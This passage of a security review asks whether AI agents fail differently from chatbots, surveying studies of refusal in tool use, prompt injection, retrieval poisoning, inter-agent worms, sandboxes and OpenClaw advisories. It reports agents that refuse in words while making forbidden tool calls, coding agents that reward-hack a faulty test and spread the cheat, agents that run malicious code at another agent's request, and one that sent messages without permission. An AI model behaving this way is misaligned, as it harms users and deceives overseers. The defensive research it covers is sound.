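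Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by running the same model in chat and with tools, in agents with different designs, and with instructions from different sources.

### The same model in chat and with tools

One early result, now mainly of historical interest, concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that, as a browser agent, GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people had rewritten the prompts, although it refused the same requests in chat. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five models with and without the ability to retrieve outside information. Retrieval lowered refusal rates on all four benchmarks, and a prompt asking for safe behaviour only partly restored them.

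The most informative comparison is by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, because they moved eight open-weight models from chat to tool use in steps. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tests for agents, and kept the wording of each request the same. Only the surrounding instructions and the available tools changed. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

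| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Chat, with a system prompt written for an agent | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, but the model must reply in words | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools visible, and the model must use them | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to their refusal rates. Showing them the tools lowered the rates for all eight, and telling them to use the tools lowered the rates further. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The second and third rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Rodríguez and colleagues used another model to judge the chat replies but checked for harmful tool calls in the later settings.

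These results suggest that chat tests are poor predictors of an agent's behaviour. Most of the models refused at similar rates in chat, but their refusal rates with tools varied widely, and the models that refused most in chat were often not the ones that refused most with tools.

When a model had tools, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from its internal activity whether a request was harmful, but the signal of harm had to be much stronger than without tools before the model refused.

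Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five models. They wrote matching chat and tool versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, including 384 harmful requests per model. Of the harmful requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the tool version. The agents had tools but no memory or planning software, so the gap can appear even in a simple agent. However, the wording also differed, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions mentioned none.

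Command R's 10% rate makes it look safer than it was. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same problem when they tested six models in six regulated fields. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude's advantage came mostly from using tools less often, since in runs where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

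Cartagena and Teixeira also measured how often a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway, a failure that a chatbot without tools can't have. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs even when the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. When the prompt instead encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound. The researchers scored the model's final reply, so a model could have fetched records, recognised them as confidential and then declined to share them. But the tool descriptions had already identified the data as sensitive, and in most of the 219 cases the model made exactly one forbidden call.

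This is perhaps the chat comparisons' best candidate for a new kind of failure. A chatbot only produces replies, while an agent's reply and actions can disagree, so someone who monitors only the replies would count these runs as safe. Still, ordinary software can fail in a similar way, such as when a shop's website displays an error message after charging the customer's card.

All these studies test harmful requests from the user, but in the email attack the harmful instruction comes from a stranger. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with 11 different models on 2,254 cases, including attacks of this kind. Injection methods developed for chat models caused the intended harm in 22.9% of cases on average. The paper's own methods, designed for agents, did so in 47.4%. They included spreading an attack over several turns and hiding it in files the agent consults.

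The comparison shows that a tester who tries only chat attacks on an agent will miss many of its weaknesses. But the difference may not arise because the target is an agent. The chat methods were well known, and developers increasingly train models to resist them, whereas the new methods were designed to get past existing defences. New attacks on chat models might also have done better than old ones.

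### The same model in different agents

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight kinds of agent that differed in how they planned, stored memories, used tools and delegated work. The tasks came from 91 research questions, and each agent worked over several turns while the researchers gradually introduced attacks from 14 classes. They counted a "security break" when, for example, an agent used a tool without authorisation, treated an outsider's text as an order from its principal, or stored an attacker's instruction in its memory.

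The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Since the model was the same, Puppala and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, especially broader access to tools, more retries, and weaker separation between planning, memory and permission to act. The four classes of attack with the highest average rates all have at least a rough precedent in ordinary security:

| Attack class | Average break rate | Closest older problem |
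|---|---|---|
| Running up the victim's bills ("denial of wallet") | 62% | Denial of service |
| Confusing the agent about who has authority | 54% | Confused deputy |
| Poisoning the documents it retrieves | 47% | Trusting unchecked data |
| Manipulating its plan | 44% | None that is very close |

Direct and indirect prompt injection both had rates below 20%. This doesn't mean that malicious text was harmless, because several other classes also use it. Puppala and colleagues classify attacks by the part of the agent they target, so a poisoned document counts as retrieval poisoning even if it contains an injected instruction.

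The eight agents differed in many ways at once, so the overall ranking can't show which differences mattered. Puppala and colleagues therefore switched off individual features in two of the agents. With lasting memory off, retrieval poisoning and plan manipulation caused up to 35% fewer breaks. Turning off retries made the agents much less exposed to attacks on the victim's budget.

The researchers also loosened the agents' settings, one at a time. Denial of wallet rose from 58% to 81%, abuse of code execution from 22% to 49%, and attacks through delegation from 18% to 46%. Retrieval poisoning and plan manipulation changed by less than 10 percentage points.

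An ordinary software review should do reasonably well at predicting failures caused by a missing spending limit or unrestricted code execution, because a reviewer could spot these flaws without knowing anything about language models. A review of permissions would be less likely to find retrieval poisoning and plan manipulation, which depend more on the information the model relies on and stores.

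The broad finding that architecture matters is more trustworthy than the exact ranking. Each agent's average includes only the attacks that apply to it, so the eight agents didn't all face the same test. The paper also inconsistently marks all eight as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its own rule normally means a break rate of at least 30%, but gives an average below 20% for that class.

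*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) supports that finding with tests of commercial products. The researchers ran the model Kimi-K2.5 in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a cloud service built on OpenClaw. Attacks that tried to spread from one computer to others succeeded in 8.33% of tests with OpenClaw and 66.67% with KimiClaw, even though KimiClaw has a filter that blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms.

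Wang and colleagues think KimiClaw's more extensive tool use and looser controls are the likely explanation, but they didn't switch these off to check. The percentages also match 1 and 8 successes in 12 tests, so the sample for this type of attack may have been very small.

Changing the model also affected the results. OpenClaw never sent stolen data out in the tests with GPT-5.4-Mini, but did so 20% of the time with Kimi-K2.5. A company therefore can't assess an agent by testing only its model or only its software. We would expect this whether the two parts combine in an ordinary way or agents have dangers of their own.

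### Instructions from users, tools and other agents

An agent may respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent asked it to, though the request used no prompt injection or other trick. The researchers used the same agent structure in every test, so they attribute the result to the models' trust in other agents.

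A tester who acted only as a user could easily miss this flaw. But ordinary software has a similar one when services carry out any request from inside a company's network without checking who sent it. The result is also from July 2025, and because every model failed, it doesn't show whether some were more susceptible than others.

A more recent experiment with no attacker suggests that the effect of the source depends heavily on the model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents couldn't answer. In one condition, the prompt contained a directive about declining to answer, and in another, the search tool returned a refusal. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24.4% of the questions without either measure, 32.3% with the directive and 83.7% when the tool returned a refusal.

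Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did the opposite, declining 17.3% of the questions with the directive but only 3.2% when the tool refused, compared with 1.4% with neither. Unlike a general directive, a tool's refusal probably gives the agent information about the particular question, so the experiment may have changed more than the source.

An agent that gives little weight to text from tools may be harder to hijack through a malicious web page, but it may also ignore a tool that correctly tells it to stop. The experiment didn't test malicious instructions, so it can't show which effect matters more.

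### Cheating that spread without an attacker

Other agents can affect an agent's behaviour without asking it to do anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model as a separate agent in each round it took part in. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and main analysis of each before running it.

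Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

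In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7% cheated. In the second, agents worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents in these teams began cheating without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

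Vaid then changed the label on a cheat in the record but kept the code the same. Agents copied the cheat much less often when the label was "rejected", but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

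Agents also cheated more often when the record attributed the cheat to a teammate (84 of 84) than when it appeared as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84, while a message from the cheater recommending the approach made no difference.

Cheating could also spread widely, though this depended heavily on the task. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

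The cheating habit also differs from an instruction that an attacker saves in an agent's memory, because most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

These agents are closer to rogue agents than to compromised ones, like the assistant in the gym case. The experiments are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can be misleading, because the same model with the same rule went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating.

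These results are weaker evidence that the failure is specific to agents. Vaid also tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without tools, giving each a prompt that contained the files and taking a single reply. These models were also more likely to cheat when the files contained a cheat that had been accepted. A tester could therefore have found this weakness in an ordinary model by putting the right text in its prompt. It is hard to know which text to try, however, and a team of agents can produce it without anyone planning to.

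The size of the effect may differ in other models, since about 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. In all 84 runs where an accepted cheat was visible, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat.

### How much ordinary restrictions prevent

If the danger from agents comes mostly from ordinary software flaws, ordinary security measures should remove most of it. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested this by changing only the tools the agent could use, not the model or prompt. The agents ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls access through capabilities, the solution Hardy described in 1988. The attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads during a simulated task.

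When the agent had every tool available, 358 of 747 attacks (48%) succeeded. When it had only the tools its task needed, 52 (7%) succeeded. The restriction may have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, it completed 58% of its tasks instead of 68%, but with only 37 tasks, that difference could easily be chance.

Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that always tried to carry out the attack. With the restricted tools, the script succeeded in 67 of the 248 attacks (27%) that had worked with every tool available. The model fell for 48% of attacks and the permissions allowed 27%, so if the two are independent, about 0.48 × 0.27 = 13% of attacks should succeed. The actual rate was lower, at 7%, so extra danger from combining a model with tools isn't needed to explain these results.

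This calculation is only a rough check. The model may have been less likely to follow the attacks that the permissions allowed. The 48% also comes from a model that already had tools, so the calculation can't show whether a chat test would have predicted that rate.

All the successful attacks used tools that the task required. About half used the function for sending money. The agent needed it to pay a bill, and the attacker used it to pay himself. Capabilities can limit an agent to making payments, but they don't determine whether a particular payment is right.

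Alhindi's other experiment involved a team of five agents that processed invoices for a small company. It used Meta's rule of thumb that an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and change something or send information out. Each agent followed the rule, but the team as a whole broke it, because the agent that read email could pass text to agents with access to private data and the bank.

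In 40 runs with a malicious email, the attacker's note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details 7 times. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracted only a few fields from each invoice. In 40 more runs, the note never reached any agent.

Checking the agents one at a time would have missed this flaw, which supports the idea that teams of agents can fail in ways that their members don't. But Alhindi predicted the flaw before running the team, by tracing which programs could pass information to which others. Security specialists can trace these connections in any system, with or without a language model.

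Sandboxes, which limit the files, commands and network addresses that a program can reach, also stop many attacks. In a test reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a real sandbox and its approval checks stopped 61 of 66 malicious commands. The other five took effect, and there was one genuine escape from the sandbox.

The researchers started with 94 commands and excluded 28 from this count, including 11 that ran but had no effect. Those 11 might still do damage on another computer. Counting them as having got past the sandbox raises its failure rate from 5 in 66 (8%) to 16 in 77 (21%).

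*AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack that spreads from one agent to another. When the researchers limited OpenClaw to six read-only commands, the attack never succeeded with any of the four models. This result was almost guaranteed, because every version of the attack needed a command that wasn't on the list. The result still shows that an existing OpenClaw setting could stop an attack designed specifically for agents.

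Strict limits can also stop useful work. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) observed no harm from attacks on coding agents in a restrictive sandbox, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Some tasks required uploading a report, which the sandbox blocked. When a separate program sent approved requests on the agents' behalf, the uploads worked again, but attackers could get an agent to include secrets in them.

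Software limits can reduce data leaks without making the model itself behave better. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, rules that blocked forbidden tool calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral prompt. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the rules. This fits the view that an agent has two separate problems, a model that makes bad choices and software that allows them.

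Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. All four enforced file permissions at the same level of privilege as the code that processed incoming text, a problem operating systems solved long ago by separating the two. All four also put trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt, which Pirch and colleagues compare to letting programs share memory that should be isolated. They think established techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some of the agents' capabilities are insecure by design.

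### Artificial tasks, changing models and different failures

Few of these experiments resemble an agent's normal work. Cartagena and Teixeira used imitation tools that returned every record, whatever the model requested. Vaid's agents faced a test that no honest solution could pass. Alhindi chose each agent's tools using AgentDojo's solution to the task, which makes the 7% a best case. Somebody setting up an email assistant doesn't know in advance what each message will require, and would probably have to allow more tools.

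The results can also depend on how researchers recognise a failure. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents 5,629 times with malicious add-ons. They estimate that the add-ons got Gemini CLI to attempt a harmful command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. Three language models judged the runs by majority vote, and the combined labels agreed well with a human check. But on Qwen Code the individual judges agreed no more than by chance, and using only one of them could have changed the estimated rate for that agent by more than 20 percentage points.

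Models are also changing quickly. Alhindi used gpt-4o-mini, and Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in February 2026 with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which now have successors. Newer models aren't uniformly safer or easier to predict. Vaid mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid found the reverse with Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's models. Opus 5.5 resisted cheating in every run but mostly ignored a search tool that refused to help.

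A larger problem is that most of the experiments measure how often agents fail, and a higher rate doesn't by itself mean a different kind of failure. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat and 10% when it had to use tools. Inadequate refusal training could explain both rates, though anyone deploying the model as an agent should still test it with tools.

Evidence that agents fail in a different way, and not just at a different rate, would have to show something like a different cause or a remedy that stops working. Rodríguez and colleagues have some evidence about causes. In seven of their eight models, they identified some neurons that helped represent harm in chat and others that did so during tool use. Disabling either set caused more disruption in its own setting than in the other. Tool use therefore seems to involve partly different processes inside the model, but that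 doesn't mean developers would need a different remedy. Training models to refuse harmful tool calls as well as harmful questions might be enough.

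## What vulnerability reports from deployed agent software show

Vulnerability reports give some evidence of which flaws turn up in agents that people have installed, which experiments on artificial tasks can't show. When somebody finds a flaw in a product, the maintainers often publish an advisory describing it, and many flaws also get a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Researchers have collected hundreds of these reports for agent software, mostly for one product.

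That product is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer. The user sends it requests through a messaging service such as Telegram or Slack, and it can run commands, edit files and operate a browser to carry them out. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw at the end of that month. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, so security researchers were examining it before it had a mature process for handling their reports.

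### 470 advisories for one agent

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified the 470 advisories that OpenClaw accumulated between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted them by the component in which the flaw occurs:

| Component | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other components and checks their credentials | 121 | 25.7% |
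| Channel input | Receives messages from 15 platforms and checks who sent them | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands the agent may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | Confines the agent's tools to a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Distributes add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds all the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
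| Three others | Host computer, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of the flaws in these reports would be familiar to anyone who reviews ordinary software. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, every user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change. OpenClaw accepted either one when it checked a sender against the list of people allowed to give it orders, so a stranger could get in by changing their display name to one on the list, such as "alice". Thirteen advisories describe this mistake on different messaging platforms. In the Telegram version, the project's own tests treated it as intended behavior. The developers fixed it by deleting the code that compared names, without changing the language model.

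The command policy had a similar problem with names. It compared the text of a command with a list, but the same command can be written in several ways. For example, one rule blocked a sorting tool's "compress-program" option but allowed the shortened form "compress-prog", which the tool also accepts.

Some flaws were more serious when combined. One of OpenClaw's tools accepted any address for the gateway, so a single request from the model could send the gateway's login token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then log in as an operator, add programs to the list of approved commands, and run them on the user's computer. Developers of ordinary software also forget to check addresses and protect administrative functions. The agent matters mainly at the start of this attack, when the attacker must get the model to make the request.

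These examples may not be typical of the whole collection. The detailed analysis by Suwansathit and colleagues mostly uses counts from a February snapshot of 190 advisories, and the mix changed afterwards. For example, the command policy's share of advisories fell from 24.2% to 16.4%.

### A new stage of attack with few advisories

Even so, Suwansathit and colleagues think attacks on agents include something new. They divide an attack into six stages, five of them from MITRE's ATT&CK: initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. They add "context manipulation" between initial access and execution, a stage in which the attacker corrupts the text the model reasons from so that the model requests harmful actions on its own. They say ATT&CK has no equivalent because only AI agents put a language model between input and execution.

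The context window, where this manipulation happens, accounts for only 11 of the 470 advisories, but that share probably understates how much this new stage matters.

Advisories record things that developers could fix, so the number for a stage may not show how often attackers use it. Phishing starts many break-ins, for example, but software projects don't publish advisories about employees who believe phishing emails. An attacker could also reach the model's context through a flaw elsewhere, such as the display-name mistake. Suwansathit and colleagues mark five components as exploitable at the context manipulation stage, and together those have 161 advisories, or 34% of the total. That share is an overestimate, because it includes every channel input flaw, and some of those only leak credentials. The advisories therefore put the share somewhere between 2.3% and 34%, which is too wide a range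 to support much of a conclusion.

The project's rules also keep down the number of prompt injection advisories. One version of OpenClaw's security policy lists "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. Another version excludes prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, login or sandbox check. Under either version, a researcher who showed only that an email could make the model misuse its legitimate access would have had no reason to expect an advisory.

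The advisories that do concern the context window show that the problem occurs in practice. In four of them, OpenClaw put external text into the model's prompt without accounting for instructions it might contain. The text came from Slack channel details, headers in an error log, the names of linked resources, and file paths. An attacker who could choose a file's name could therefore put instructions in the prompt.

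In a fifth, OpenClaw stored messages sent from one agent session to another as if the user had typed them, so an attacker who had manipulated the sending session could give orders to the receiving one. The developers fixed this by labelling each message with its origin.

The claim that context manipulation has no equivalent is true only in a narrow sense. ATT&CK may lack this stage, but MITRE's ATLAS already lists prompt injection. ATT&CK itself includes phishing, in which an attacker controls what a person believes and the person then uses their own access. Suwansathit and colleagues describe context manipulation in nearly the same terms, as controlling what the model "believes". The difference is that the attacker deceives software instead of a person. Whether that justifies a new stage depends on whether the list is meant to classify attacks by method or by victim.

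Suwansathit and colleagues also argue that ordinary policy enforcement alone can't deal with context manipulation, because the request looks legitimate to the software that checks the agent's actions. This is right about attacks that misuse a tool the task needs. But Alhindi's restrictions on tools stopped most injected instructions without any change to the model. The remedy Suwansathit and colleagues propose is also policy enforcement. They want every piece of text in the prompt tagged with its source, and the agent's software to use the tags when it decides which actions to allow. That would be a new kind of check, and hard to apply once a model has combined several texts into one request.

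### What users and developers reported

Advisories miss many of the problems that people have when they set up an agent. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and 358 OpenClaw GitHub issues with a security label. Two language models picked out 1,218 Reddit posts that might be relevant, and the researchers reduced these to 162 by hand. They also kept 180 of the GitHub issues.

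They then assigned CWE entries to each report, allowing several where the evidence supported them. This produced 521 labels of 59 types, which they put into eight groups:

| Group | Labels | Share | Most frequent CWE entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | CWE-284, improper access control |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | CWE-20, improper input validation |
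| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | CWE-829, functionality from an untrusted source |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | CWE-522, poorly protected credentials |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | CWE-918, server-side request forgery |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | CWE-693, protection mechanism failure |

A label means that a report contains evidence of a type of weakness, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone could exploit it. Still, the results resemble those from the advisories, since gateways and sender checks also largely concern access.

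Akhond and colleagues think the CWE labels don't fully explain why these weaknesses are risky in an agent. They therefore describe six mechanisms that connect the groups:

| Mechanism | What happens | Related groups |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the boundary between instructions and data | The agent treats outside text as guidance on how to behave | Injection |
| Privilege expansion through tools | The model uses tools with more access than the request needs | Access, Execution |
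| Persistent exposure of context | Secrets that enter the agent's context come out in replies, logs or summaries | Exposure, Secrets |
| Transfer of trust to add-ons | Third-party skills and plugins become part of the trusted system | Execution |
| Resource amplification | An agent that is always on repeats tasks without the user noticing | Resources |
| Weak observability and approval | Nobody can tell what the agent did or why | Monitoring |

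In one case of resource amplification, a Reddit user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Ordinary programs also get stuck in loops, although a loop is more expensive when every step is billed. Privilege expansion is close to the confused deputy problem. The collapse of the boundary between instructions and data is the best candidate for a weakness that older software lacks, and it already has a CWE entry, CWE-1427.

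The mechanisms are interpretations. Akhond and colleagues say the mechanisms aren't additional coding labels, so nobody recorded which of the 342 reports showed which mechanism. The study therefore can't show how often an agent-specific mechanism contributed, or how often an ordinary mistake explained the whole problem. Those counts would have been useful evidence for or against a new category.

Comments on the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. Restricting the agent's access made up 27% of them, isolating it from the rest of the computer 17%, monitoring 14%, and checking add-ons 12%. Managing credentials, requiring human approval and limiting network exposure accounted for 10% each.

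People made the same suggestions for different groups of problems. They recommended isolation, for instance, for problems with access, execution and exposure. If a category is supposed to point developers to a remedy, this counts against the existing categories, because developers can't tell from the group what to do. But it doesn't favour a category for agents either, because most of the advice is what a security specialist would give about any powerful program from an untrusted source.

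Part of the overlap may also come from the method. The average Reddit post had two CWE labels, so one piece of advice could easily relate to several groups. The suggestions also came from Reddit users, and nobody tested them.

### Labels broad enough to fit almost anything

Akhond and colleagues could describe all these reports with CWE entries, but that doesn't show that the CWE already covers agents adequately. A list can cover everything if its entries are so broad that they tell the reader very little, and MITRE discourages people from using the top three entries in the table to label real vulnerabilities.

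MITRE classes CWE-284, improper access control, as a "pillar", the most abstract level in the CWE. It says that people often misuse this entry in reports with little information and that it is "not useful for trend analysis". It recommends narrower entries, such as missing authorisation (CWE-862) or missing authentication (CWE-306). MITRE makes the same complaint about CWE-20, improper input validation, and adds that people often choose it when the real mistake was in how a program transformed the input. CWE-200 has a different problem because it describes the loss of confidential information, which is a consequence, and according to MITRE, more than 400 other entries describe mistakes that can lead to it.

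All three labels fit the email attack, but somebody who read them in a database would learn only that the assistant failed to restrict access to something, that it failed to check some input, and that information got out. CWE-1427 and CWE-250 would also show that a model had mistaken a stranger's text for an instruction and that the assistant could send contracts to any address.

The three groups led by these labels contain 70% of all the labels in the study, though many of those will be narrower entries. So mapping everything shows that the reports are compatible with the CWE, which is much weaker than showing that the CWE describes them well.

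The loose fit may not be the CWE's fault. Reddit posts often lack technical detail, and Akhond and colleagues chose higher-level entries when they couldn't tell what had gone wrong in the software. They preferred specific entries for GitHub issues, which had more detail. People also overuse broad labels for software unrelated to agents. CIRCL's *Improper Input Validation* counts 16,709 vulnerabilities under CWE-20, one of these labels.

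A new category might make this worse. When a report has little detail, "vulnerable agent" would be as easy to apply as "improper access control", and it would give even less information about the mistake.

One of the Reddit reports fits its CWE label poorly for a different reason. A user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Akhond and colleagues give this as an example of an access weakness, but CWE-284 concerns a product that fails to keep out an unauthorised actor, and here the actor was the user's own agent. The post doesn't mention an attacker, so the cause may have been a rogue agent, a compromised one, or a badly explained setting, and the CWE label would be the same for all three.

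### Vulnerabilities in other agent software

Most of the evidence beyond OpenClaw concerns software for MCP, the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft's figure of 99 CVEs for such software in 2025 probably comes from an analysis by Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee, who also studied 99 CVEs from that year. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a blog post from the security company Helmet, reports that about 60% of these CVEs were command injection vulnerabilities.

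*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports a far lower count of 24 CVE records. A search of the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" returned 119 results for January 2025 to February 2026, and 108 remained after duplicates and invalid records were removed. In 72 of these, "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Another 8 mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 were incomplete or unconfirmed.

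Restoring those last 12 would bring the total to only 36, so strict rules don't explain most of the difference from 99. The rest of the difference probably comes from how each team searched. The number of "agent vulnerabilities" in a year can vary by a factor of about four depending on who counts them.

Most of the flaws in the smaller set are of old types. He and colleagues matched 23 of the 24 vulnerabilities with ordinary CWE entries. Command injection, running an attacker's code, and reading files outside a permitted folder made up two thirds of the cases. They attributed 18 of the 24 to insufficient checks on input.

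Anthropic's tool for Git, a system that tracks changes to code, had one of these flaws. It passed values from the agent to the command line without cleaning them, so anyone who could choose the values could run commands. An attacker could do that by controlling the program that called the tool, or by using prompt injection to get a model to call it with values the attacker chose. Both cases are command injection and have the same fix, so the existing category works well for the tool's developer, but it can't be used to count how often attackers could reach such flaws by manipulating an agent.

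*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives 100 advisories both a CWE label and a heading from OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. Advisories labelled CWE-77, command injection, fell under at least four OWASP headings: Excessive Agency (8 times), Supply Chain (5), Prompt Injection (5) and Improper Output Handling (4). The CWE label identifies the mistake in the code, while the OWASP heading gives more information about how a model or its surroundings made the mistake dangerous. A database that recorded only the CWE label would group all 22 cases together.

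The model's role may also affect which mistakes are common. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that software in the language-model ecosystem has much the same mix of CWE types as conventional software. But injection and execution weaknesses made up 65.9% of "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, in which the model itself is part of the problem. This is some evidence that a model in the loop changes the risk, but weaker evidence for a new category, because the study used existing CWE entries to describe the difference.

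Other researchers have started from existing entries. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) sorts 51 CWE entries into four kinds of threat, according to whether they involve an agent's tools, its data, its prompts or the protocol. Nine of the entries fall under prompts, including CWE-441, the confused deputy entry. The grouping works a little like a facet, since it adds information about agents without replacing the original labels.

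If whoever writes a vulnerability record also noted in a facet that an agent was involved, researchers would save a great deal of work later, and their counts might agree better. He et al. had to read records to find out which "MCP" each one referred to. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to sort CVEs into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain, and those that involve attacks on AI.

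### Flaws that never get an advisory

Most of this evidence comes from OpenClaw, and its design affects the results. An agent without a gateway can't have gateway flaws, and one that supports a single messaging service can make a mistake about display names only once. The thirteen advisories about that mistake are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirteen. The results also depend on where researchers chose to look. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and different auditors might have spent their time on the model's prompts.

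More fundamentally, advisories favour flaws that developers can patch. OpenClaw's developers can stop copying Slack channel details into a prompt, and an advisory can list the version that contains the fix. But the developers can't release a version in which the model never mistakes a malicious message for a legitimate one. Even the 11 context window advisories provide little evidence of how susceptible the model itself is, because the ones that Suwansathit and colleagues describe concern software that mishandled text before it reached the model.

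The CVE system may draw the line in a similar place. According to *No CVE No Problem*, a page from the security company Zafran, a CVE working group on AI suggests that prompt injections that only get past a system's detection would generally not receive a CVE number, while those that lead to a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, could. The email attack might qualify under this approach because it leaked a contract, but it probably wouldn't if the assistant it fooled had no access to anything confidential.

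CWE-1427, the specific label for prompt injection, is rarely used. GCVE lists 32 vulnerabilities under it in one copy of its database, and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 in another. MITRE allows the label for real vulnerabilities, so researchers aren't avoiding it because of a rule like the one for CWE-20. They may be labeling the consequences instead, or the flaws may never reach the database.

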